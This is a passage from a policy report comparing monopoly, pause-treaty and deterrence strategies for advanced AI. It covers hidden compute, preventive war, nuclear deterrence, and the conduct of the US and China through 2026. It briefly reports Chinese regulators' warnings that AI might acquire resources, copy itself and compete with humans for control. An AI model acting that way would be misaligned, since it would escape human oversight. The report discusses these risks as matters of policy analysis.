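| 2-fold | Round figure for slowed research | 6.1 years |
| 3-fold | Estimate cited in the MIRI draft | 3.8 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | The highest estimate | 1.0 year |

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. For this example to last ten years, the annual saving in compute from new methods would have to slow to about 1.5-fold. Plan A would hold back such methods, which explains most of the difference between the two estimates. Finding more of the hidden chips helps much less. If inspectors missed only 0.5% of chips, the sixfold case would lengthen by just seven months, whereas slowing the saving from sixfold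 to twofold adds almost four years. The estimates also have different endpoints, since a decisive strategic advantage may take far more compute than the world had at the start.

A deal probably could not slow the development of new methods much. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. To slow it further, the parties would have to restrict the research itself, which is the hardest thing for inspectors to check.

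A hidden project might also gain less from new methods than the headline rates imply, because some methods work best at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage over the older design was equivalent to 6 times as much compute in tiny training runs, but 28 times as much in runs a hundred times larger. If future methods behave the same way, a project with a sixty-seventh of the world's chips would gain less from them than the open projects would.

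But nobody trains a model on all the world's chips at once, so the example probably sets too high a threshold. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A search like Plan A's would miss about 300,000 chips today. If each matched an H100, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days at the rate the MIRI draft assumes. If they were scattered and ran at a tenth of that efficiency, they would need about six weeks.

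The day after Kaplan's disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argued that it undermined Plan A, which makes new methods public on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them is under inspection. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosed figure covers most of the year's models and that the largest may well have needed more. The hidden chips could also reproduce only existing models, and a project trying to go further would need many more for experiments. Still, the disclosure means that the size of a training run gives inspectors little warning.

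Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish draws a similar conclusion in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs grow little. Since June, Anthropic has wanted regulation to start at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a limit on training compute has to fall tenfold every 15 months to hold the permitted models at the same level of ability.

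Instead of compute, inspectors could monitor pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its makers train it to solve problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits on it. But according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan found that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, although o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of ability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with resident auditors and direct measurement of how much AI speeds up research.

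A pause therefore has to restrain both chips and methods, though its designers may be tempted to restrain one less strictly. *Additional research for Plan A* reports Tom Davidson's objection that the plan builds up "dry tinder", a vast stock of chips that companies could turn to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. In Gan's model, more chips also shorten the time a state has to respond. A deal that froze the number of chips would avoid this, but any further progress would have to come from new methods, which a hidden project can copy. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues restricts research but lets members keep buying chips under supervision, so it leaves the problem in Gan's model largely unsolved.

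### What governments cannot undo

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether a government that does not want to pause today would still be able to if it wanted to in five years. Barnett lists fifteen developments that would make restraint harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each. Barnett works at MIRI and assesses these developments against a treaty like the institute's own draft, so the analysis is strictest about what would break that kind of agreement.

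Barnett considers four of the fifteen reversible. These are mostly political, such as AI companies gaining too much influence, or states refusing inspection or lacking the means to enforce an agreement. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to untracked locations and of techniques for training on many small clusters. The remaining five are almost impossible to reverse. They are continued progress in methods, the arrival of new methods that need much less compute, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that act on their own.

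Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can greatly speed up the building of a harmful successor, even if the model itself is harmless. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to monitor every small cluster able to run it, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a state could not prove that it had deleted every copy.

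Nobody knows when any of these points will arrive, so Barnett advises governments to act early, while precautions impose little burden. The advice is sound for chips, because governments can register who owns them without committing anyone to a pause. It is harder to follow for methods, because a government cannot keep the option of restricting them later without slowing useful research now.

### The same clock under deterrence

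Under MAIM, states stop one another from reaching the point where AI takes over AI research, but they continue to build data centres. This is close to Gan's case of two evenly matched countries. Suppose a state that reaches that point today needs twelve months to build a decisive lead. If it reaches the point after d more months of compute growth, the same lead takes 17.3 × ln(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months. That is 7.0 months after a one-year delay and 3.9 months after a two-year delay.

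A state needs part of that time to notice its rival's project, decide what to do and sabotage it. If these steps take four months, a state that starts with eight months to spare has three after one year and none after two. A doubling in the pace of research, like the one METR found at Anthropic, has the same effect as another year of growth in compute. The total time, including those four months, then becomes 7.0 months at the outset, 3.9 after one year and 2.0 after two. A state that relies on deterrence would have to respond faster every year, even if its rival had done nothing wrong.

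Sabotage has an advantage over restarting one's own research, which is the response in Gan's model. A state that sets its rival back three months gives itself three more months to respond, and its own projects have not sat idle in the meantime. But as methods improve, projects need fewer chips, which leaves saboteurs with smaller targets. Saboteurs also have to strike before training ends if the finished model is the danger. Damaging a data centre afterwards would slow any research that needs thousands of copies of the model, but would not remove the model.

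Deterrence is weakest if AI progress speeds itself up. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates a chance of about 60% that software progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, once AI had automated AI research. It also estimates that the remaining improvements in efficiency would amount to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates, though by its own account this involves a good deal of guesswork. If a year's progress took one month, a state that needed four months to respond would act only after its rival had made four years' worth of progress.

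### How long a monopolist can afford to be careful

A state seeking a monopoly can be cautious only until its rival catches up. In Gan's simulation, a leader that is six months ahead can stop alone for 12 months to do safety research. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, but uses up the entire lead. These figures hold only if the first country to finish removes the danger from the other's project. If the follower's project continues to completion, stopping cuts the chance only from 99% to 94%. A careful leader therefore gains little unless it can also stop its rival.

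Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so that the United States could slow down at the dangerous moment. Gan's results suggest that this may be the wrong time to slow down. A cap on monthly risk slows the leader mainly towards the end, when its AI is most capable, and raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. Meanwhile, the follower draws level and runs the same risks without the precautions. Spreading caution over the whole period works better. If the leader gives 5% of its compute to research on more capable AI and 25% to safety throughout, the chance falls to 41%. These percentages depend on assumed inputs as much as the treaty dates do, but in general a leader that slows down late in a race gives a follower its best chance to overtake.

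A leader can also slow the follower. In a simplified version of Gan's model, a 10% cut in the follower's own research and a 10% cut in what it learns from the leader each add about 0.6 months, so the leader should choose whichever is easier. ChinaTalk reports some success against copying. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious users, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data harvested by imitators by 90 to 99%. But Chinese resellers still offer access through foreign servers. Customers can also see each action a model takes when it writes software, and Chinese companies can train on those actions without seeing the reasoning.

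Better training methods shorten even a lead based on chips, because they reduce the compute needed to train an equally capable model. When that requirement fell threefold a year, a rival with a sixteenth of the leader's compute needed two and a half years to catch up to the leader's current model. At sixfold a year it needs about a year and a half, and at sixtyfold about eight months, provided it learns the methods. A leader that automated its research and kept the results secret could prevent this, because its rival would have no new methods to copy and far fewer chips for discovering its own. But the leader would then depend on secrecy at companies that, by most accounts, could not yet keep out a determined state.

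## How each strategy could lead to war

Even a careful, well-informed state may use force if it is running out of time to stop a rival. A bid for monopoly could provoke a strike on the leading project. Under deterrence, a state could attack because of a false alarm, and under a pause, members could attack a country that broke the treaty or never signed it.

### Why a rational state might attack early

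War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem: a state that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself to respect the settlement once it has more power.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by going to war, whoever wins. One state is declining. Its chance of winning is 70% today but will be 10% in two years. Fighting now is worth 50 to the declining state and 10 to its rival, so both would do better with a permanent split that gave the declining state 60 and the rival 40. But in two years the declining state would lose more by fighting than by giving way, so the rival could take everything. The declining state therefore attacks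 now, unless the rival immediately hands over at least 50 in a form that it cannot take back.

A declining state can also build up its forces, but the danger remains. According to Military Strategy Magazine, preventive war attracts leaders because it promises to end the danger.

Superintelligence could shift power further and faster than any earlier weapon. *Against racing to AGI* considers preventive war especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any such promise would work, and say that an American promise of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, for example. A leader could reassure its rivals more by giving them chips or a copy of the model, which it could not easily take back. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help states make binding commitments, but someone would have to build it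 first.

Fearon's theory takes the shift in power as given. *Known Unknowns* (Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, 2014) treats it as the result of a state's decision to arm. If a rival can see that decision and would rather fight than accept the shift, the threat of attack deters the state from arming, and there is no war. War becomes possible when the shift would be large and the rival cannot tell whether the state is arming. Some states then arm in the hope that nobody will notice, and others attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Their theory supports MAIM if states can see a bid for dominance, and predicts occasional war if they cannot.

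### When RAND expects a preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios for preventive war over AGI. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks in general.

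Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four variables behind their analysis:

- what kind of shift in power the leaders expect
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether the leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The danger of war is greatest if leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and to give the first state to build it a lasting lead. The danger is smaller if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind can still hope to catch up.

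Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warns that experts who persuade leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful may also make them more willing to attack. This is a particular problem for supporters of a pause, who need governments to fear superintelligence. A government that fears it enough to stop its own projects also has a reason to attack a rival that will not stop.

Burdette and Demelash, whose remedy resembles Mazarr's, propose dispersing and hardening data centres and building spare ones. This would weaken MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable, and would give inspectors more sites to watch under a pause.

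### A strike on the leading project

A monopoly strategy is meant to shift power, so it gives rivals a motive for preventive war from the start. If the leader's AI began to improve much faster than its rival's, the rival might first try theft and covert sabotage. If the gap kept growing, its government might decide that within a year it would be unable to refuse the leader's demands. It might then fire missiles at the leader's largest data centres and announce that it would go no further. The leader would have to either accept the loss or retaliate against a nuclear power.

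In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND explains why the leader could not deter this attack just by threatening the rival's data centres in return. A state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy a better one. The leader therefore has to threaten something worse, and the rival may doubt that it would follow through. One way to make the threat more believable is to build data centres near cities, where an attack would kill many people. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend remote sites, to limit deaths if an attack does come.

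There are good reasons to doubt that a rival would go this far. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. Attacking American laboratories would then destroy the work China hoped to copy.

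The Cuban missile crisis suggests that leaders will sometimes risk war. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and it blockaded the island despite the danger of nuclear war. Within two weeks the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles, and the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. American aircraft could photograph the Soviet missiles as they left. A government that forced a rival to shut down an AI project would find it harder to confirm compliance, because the rival could keep a copy of the model.

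The leader may also strike first, which is the case that worries Burdette and Demelash more. Before anyone has AGI, a government has to guess how valuable it would be. A state that already has it knows, may have new weapons that make an attack easier, and can expect to lose its advantage once others catch up. The American nuclear monopoly is evidence that a leader may hold back. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union in those years partly because they thought the public would not tolerate it and partly because they did not want to start another war.

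China could slow an American AI project without attacking a data centre, by blockading Taiwan to cut off the project's supply of chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Such a war would look like a territorial dispute, and even the governments fighting it might disagree about the extent to which AI had caused it.

### Whether AI could undermine nuclear retaliation

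A lead in AI is most threatening if it could remove a rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discuss three ways to do this in their essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) and in the 80,000 Hours interview. An attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build defences that stop the surviving missiles.

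Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that missile defence and submarine tracking have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor that stops it costs 10 million, the defender cannot keep up. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of designing and making military equipment tenfold or more. Once an interceptor costs 100,000 dollars, a state with a large AI lead can build them faster than its rival can afford to build missiles. It could also launch enough radar and laser satellites to search the oceans for submarines, and follow them with underwater drones. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to attack.

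Fearon's theory explains why such a shift would be dangerous, but he does not expect it to happen. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that an attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps all succeeding, and that nobody could rehearse it. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even if missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could still smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities or hide them on the seabed. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous even for the United States.

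Arithmetic supports Fearon on the first strike. If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it will destroy all ten only 60% of the time. At 99% each, at least one submarine survives in about one attempt in ten, and a submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Pimpale answers that missile defences would intercept the survivors' missiles, so the strike would not have to be perfect. But nobody can test such defences against a full attack either, and they would not stop a bomb that arrived by boat.

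Winter-Levy and Lalwani also expect states to remain able to retaliate, though they worry about periods when AI advances faster than a threatened state can adapt. Other states would have plenty of warning of some advances, because they would notice tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. But if the United States used AI to find submarines in data it already collects, Russia and China might not know that anything had changed.

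Fearon and the other sceptics have the better case in doubting that a government could ever be confident enough to attack. But its rivals may fear an attack even when it is far from that confident. Winter-Levy expects them to disperse their launchers, drive them faster and let lower-ranking officers order a launch, all of which make accidents more likely. Pimpale also expects them to attack the leader's AI and chip industries early, while sabotage can still close the gap. Leaders who agreed with Fearon would have much less reason to do any of this, since they could refuse a superintelligent rival's demands as long as they had bombs to threaten it with.

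### A false alarm or misread sabotage under deterrence

States that practise MAIM constantly threaten one another, so the main danger is that one of them acts on a mistake. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made this objection in their RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). As Mazarr recounts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they doubted intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war. They also thought neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack, which gives its rival a reason to attack too soon.

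These objections are compatible, because a state that cannot destroy hundreds of targets can still destroy five. That might be enough to provoke retaliation without ending the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the commentary mistakes self-defence for aggression. They consider a bid for total dominance the aggressive act, and think a state that threatens to sabotage it is only trying to preserve a balance of power. They also argue that the danger of acting on poor intelligence comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or sabotaging its rivals' models.

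They are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the motive for attack. But the claim about aggression concerns who would be to blame, and it does little to make war less likely. Even if both governments accept it, the one that strikes will think it is defending itself, while the one under attack will deny making a bid and consider itself the victim. MAIM also has little support in international law. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war, which forestalls an imminent attack, may be legal, but that preventive war usually is not.

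IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that MAIM also assumes the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. This is doubtful, since China's leaders would be gambling that the United States gives way, and US leaders might be making the same gamble about China.

The following example, constructed for this report, shows when it makes sense to act on an alarm. The intelligence agency from the section on cheating catches 90% of bids for dominance but raises a false alarm in 10% of quiet years. If bids occur in 5% of years, only 32% of its alarms are real. Suppose that a real bid leads to domination unless someone stops it, and that a strike is certain to stop it but brings a 20% risk of war. Striking after an alarm then removes a 32% chance of domination and adds a 20% chance of war, so it makes sense only if war would be less than about 1.6 times as bad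 as domination.

| Situation | Chance the alarm is real | Strike pays if war costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, and a strike always works | 32% | 1.6 times domination |
| One alarm, and a strike works 60% of the time | 32% | 1.0 times domination |
| A second, independent source agrees | 81% | 4.1 times domination |
| False alarms fall to 1% of quiet years | 83% | 4.1 times domination |
| The state expects a bid in 20% of years | 69% | 3.5 times domination |

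A government that considers nuclear war twice as bad as domination should therefore ignore a single alarm and look for a second source. But two sources that rely on the same stolen document are not independent, and searching for an independent one takes time. In the last row, the agency is no better than before, but the government starts out more suspicious, so it would strike on evidence that a less suspicious government would rightly ignore.

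A state that struck at every alarm would strike in 14% of years, and about two in three of its strikes would hit a project that threatened nobody. If two rivals both followed this rule for ten years, the chance of at least one war would be 43%. Cutting false alarms to 1% of quiet years would lower that chance to about 20%. More reliable intelligence makes each alarm a stronger reason to strike, but it makes war less likely overall because there are fewer alarms.

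Sabotage creates a different kind of mistake. Saboteurs who want to stay hidden make the damage look like an ordinary fault, so a company that knows rivals do this may suspect them whenever a training run fails. A government could mistake a power failure for sabotage and retaliate, or blame China for something a third country did. Rendall and colleagues also describe a scenario in which hackers have secretly crippled one side's systems, and that side enters a confrontation it wrongly expects to win.

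During the Cold War, officers could sometimes recognise a false alarm quickly. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Nobody could dismiss a suspected intelligence recursion so quickly. Officials might also rely on AI to interpret the evidence, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

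Mazarr doubts that strikes on data centres would address the most likely dangers. He expects a series of smaller emergencies, such as a terrorist's pathogen or an AI that causes harm on its own, which a government cannot prevent by bombing a rival's AI industry. He also notes that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest with no decisive moment approaching. He concedes that both governments might think differently if they saw a single threshold approaching.

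### Force against a treaty violator or an outsider

While everyone obeys a pause, nobody expects a sudden shift in power, so the usual motive for preventive war is missing. The danger comes from enforcing the pause. Members of a treaty like the MIRI draft accept in advance that other members may use force against a forbidden project, but a country that never signed would regard the same attack as an act of war.

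A war over enforcement would probably develop slowly. Spies might report a hidden cluster of chips, leading the treaty's members to demand an inspection. If the suspect government delayed, they would impose sanctions and set a deadline. If it missed the deadline, they would have to either attack or show every other government that the treaty's threats are empty. Mueller observes that explicit red lines make threats more credible but that leaders dislike committing themselves. Over the past decade, American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats.

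An inspection can correct a mistake before it leads to war. Suppose inspectors find 90% of violations and wrongly report a violation in 5% of innocent cases. If they investigate the alarm that has a 32% chance of being real and report a violation, that chance rises to about 90%. If a government refuses to admit them, the evidence is less clear. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in the 1990s although Iraq had destroyed most of its forbidden weapons, partly because he wanted Iran to believe that he still had some.

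Using force can also end inspections. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it had not cooperated with United Nations inspectors. The inspectors had left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. During that time outside governments knew less about Iraq's weapons, and the United States then invaded to remove an arsenal that did not exist. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and within weeks Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors. By March 2026 Iran was fighting the United States again, and it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

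Stronger violators have fared better. The United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site in 1994 but negotiated instead. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and has not been invaded. Members of an AI treaty would probably be just as cautious with Russia or India, let alone with China or the United States. Fear of escalation would therefore prevent some wars but also leave some violations unpunished.

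Members would at least have time to try other measures, such as sanctions and negotiation. In the earlier example, hidden chips took between one and eight years to match the world's original stock. These measures can achieve a lot in eight years but not much in one.

In her essay for Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps says she thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. This counts against a long pause, which would extend that period. But her argument depends on openness as much as on speed, and a pause with working inspections would provide more openness than a race between secretive projects.

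### Which path is most dangerous

The table compares the three paths from the moment a crisis begins. The judgements are the author's own.

| Path to war | Speed | Reversibility | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on a leading project | Months | Low, because neither side expects a second chance | Moderate: the project is real, but it may not be decisive |
| False alarm or misread sabotage | Hours to weeks | High after a cyberattack, low after a missile strike | High |
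| Enforcement of a treaty | Months to years | High until members use force | Low with inspectors, higher against an outsider |

Deterrence could lead to war fastest and is the most likely to do so by mistake. Escalation over a monopoly bid would be the hardest to reverse, because a rival that thinks it is about to lose everything has little reason to stop at a limited strike. The resulting war would probably also be larger. Treaty enforcement would lead to war most slowly, is the least likely to do so by mistake, and makes escalation easiest to reverse, mainly because it leaves time for an inspection before anyone attacks.

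This order assumes that leaders believe superintelligence could be decisive. If they agree with Fearon that states will still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, or with Mazarr that progress will be gradual, a strike on a leading project becomes the least likely of the three. False alarms would still be a danger under MAIM, because each side would keep saboteurs ready and might misread what the other side's saboteurs were doing.

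Treaty enforcement also loses much of its advantage if the pause begins late. Once AI can do most AI research, a violator could advance in weeks, and inspectors would not reach the site before members had to decide whether to attack. Members would be as likely to act on a false alarm as states that practise MAIM, and they would have more to fear from waiting because their own research would have stopped.

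## Whether the United States, China and the AI companies behave as the strategies presume

Each of the three strategies would work if rivals behaved in certain ways. The table lists what each strategy presumes about the United States, China and the AI companies, and how well their conduct in 2025 and 2026 matches those assumptions.

| Strategy | What it presumes | Conduct up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
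| Monopoly | China is racing to superintelligence | Doubtful for the government, more plausible for some companies |
| Monopoly | China will accept second place | Contradicted, though mildly |
| Monopoly | The leader will spend its lead on caution | Contradicted in Washington so far |
| Pause | Both governments fear loss of control enough to stop | Contradicted: both mention the danger, and neither has offered to stop |
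| Pause | Rivals will admit inspectors | Untested, with discouraging signs |
| Multipolar balance | Rivals will threaten to sabotage a bid for dominance, and mean it | Untested |
| All three | Companies will hold back when the danger is serious | Supported for short halts, contradicted for open-ended promises |

### Whether China is racing

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that people associated with the United States created and spread almost all of the story that China is racing. Many of them work in the technology industry, which benefits when Washington fears China.

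Chinese companies provide the best evidence on the other side. Alibaba announced a roadmap towards superintelligence in 2025. The forum writer jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that these companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

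In September 2026, American officials also accused six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*. The Chinese embassy had called a similar accusation in April baseless. Even if the September accusation is true, it shows only that China wants to keep up, possibly for commercial reasons alone.

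The talk of self-training is harder to dismiss. Hendrycks and colleagues fear automated research most, and a company that automated its research to reach AGI could end up with superintelligence without having aimed for it. Rendall and colleagues also rely on China's public behaviour, and a government with a covert project would try to look relaxed. They are probably right that Beijing has not organised a national race to superintelligence, but this is only modestly reassuring when dozens of capable Chinese companies are free to try to build it. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

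A monopoly strategy depends on China falling behind and accepting it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it may legally buy, because it was trying to build its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that he thought China was probably many years behind in chips. A country resigned to second place would presumably buy the chips on offer, so China seems willing to accept slower progress now to prevent Washington from cutting off its supply later.

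### Whether China fears losing control

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces Chinese regulators' warnings about loss of control to a safety framework of September 2024, which said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 regulators told developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to make sure they could detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. In July Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

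In November, a few days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. But the essay did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

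Taken at face value, these statements imply a high C, the cost that a government assigns to uncontrolled AI. Reports on Chinese official thinking also describe a gradual contest with no decisive moment, which implies a low winner's advantage. In the worked example, a government that held both views would hardly need a treaty, because when the winner's advantage is 0.5 and C is above about 0.58, pausing is its best choice whatever the rival does.

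But Beijing has not paused AI development. Perhaps the officials who write about extinction do not set industrial policy, or they consider the danger real but remote. They may also think the danger comes mainly from abroad. In September the minister for state security, Chen Yixin, named models from Anthropic and OpenAI as potentially serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. The same month *Global Times*, a state newspaper, denounced Anthropic's call to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. It had some reason for suspicion, since Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead while they slow down.

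Supporters of a pause can therefore cite language in Chinese documents that suits their case, which they could not do a few years ago. This language would make it easier for Beijing to explain a treaty to its own officials, but it does not show that Beijing would give up what a treaty would require.

### What Washington says and does

American statements about AI need careful reading because the administration has changed its vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An American official who speaks of winning at super intelligence may therefore mean chatbots and drones. The *Washington Examiner* reported that the Super Intelligence Force,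 which Trump announced on 4 October, is a task force on AI led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its name is therefore not evidence that the United States has begun a Manhattan Project.

Trump became less opposed to AI guardrails during the autumn. In mid-September, a day after Amodei called for slower progress, he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports. He also called AI executives' requests for regulation a "hoax" and said that the country needed only a strong president. Later that month, when Xi visited Washington, he ruled out slowing AI development, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By early November, Reuters reported, he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States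 far behind China.

On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* then quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation", but Bloomberg's report of the speech has "robust" instead of "globalist". The wording matters for a pause because opposing "globalist" regulation means rejecting international rules in particular, while opposing "robust" regulation means rejecting strict rules of any kind.

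The next day Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". But *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins" and that he would not accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

Over these ten weeks, Trump became more willing to admit that AI is dangerous, but he never ranked the danger above keeping the American lead. A president who believes that the winner takes everything, and that catastrophe is unlikely or manageable, fits the scenario that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, in which both states race. The guardrails he accepts do little to slow AI development.

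This does not refute Plan A, in which a president elected in 2028 makes the deal. Public opinion may push that president toward one. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites a poll in which 76% of Americans thought AI needed regulation and almost 80% of Trump voters wanted more of it. But voters who want safer chatbots may not want to let China catch up.

Washington has not adopted the monopoly strategy in the form its supporters recommended. It has no single national project, and it lets companies sell some good chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either. Washington tightened the controls again in November.

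Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled races, one among companies and one between the superpowers, and says the US government deliberately chose not to regulate. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator and warned the states not to obstruct a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". That goal resembles a monopoly, but the administration is pursuing it by leaving AI development largely to the companies. Aschenbrenner's case for a US lead depended on the government giving up some of that lead to make AI safe, and nothing this administration has said suggests it would.

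### How far the talks between Washington and Beijing have got

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and planned a fourth meeting for December. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses "SI" instead of "AI".

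Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, compared the channel to the Cold War link between the White House and the Kremlin. He also said the most advanced American chips were not up for discussion, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. Both presidents resisted calls from parts of the American technology industry to slow down.

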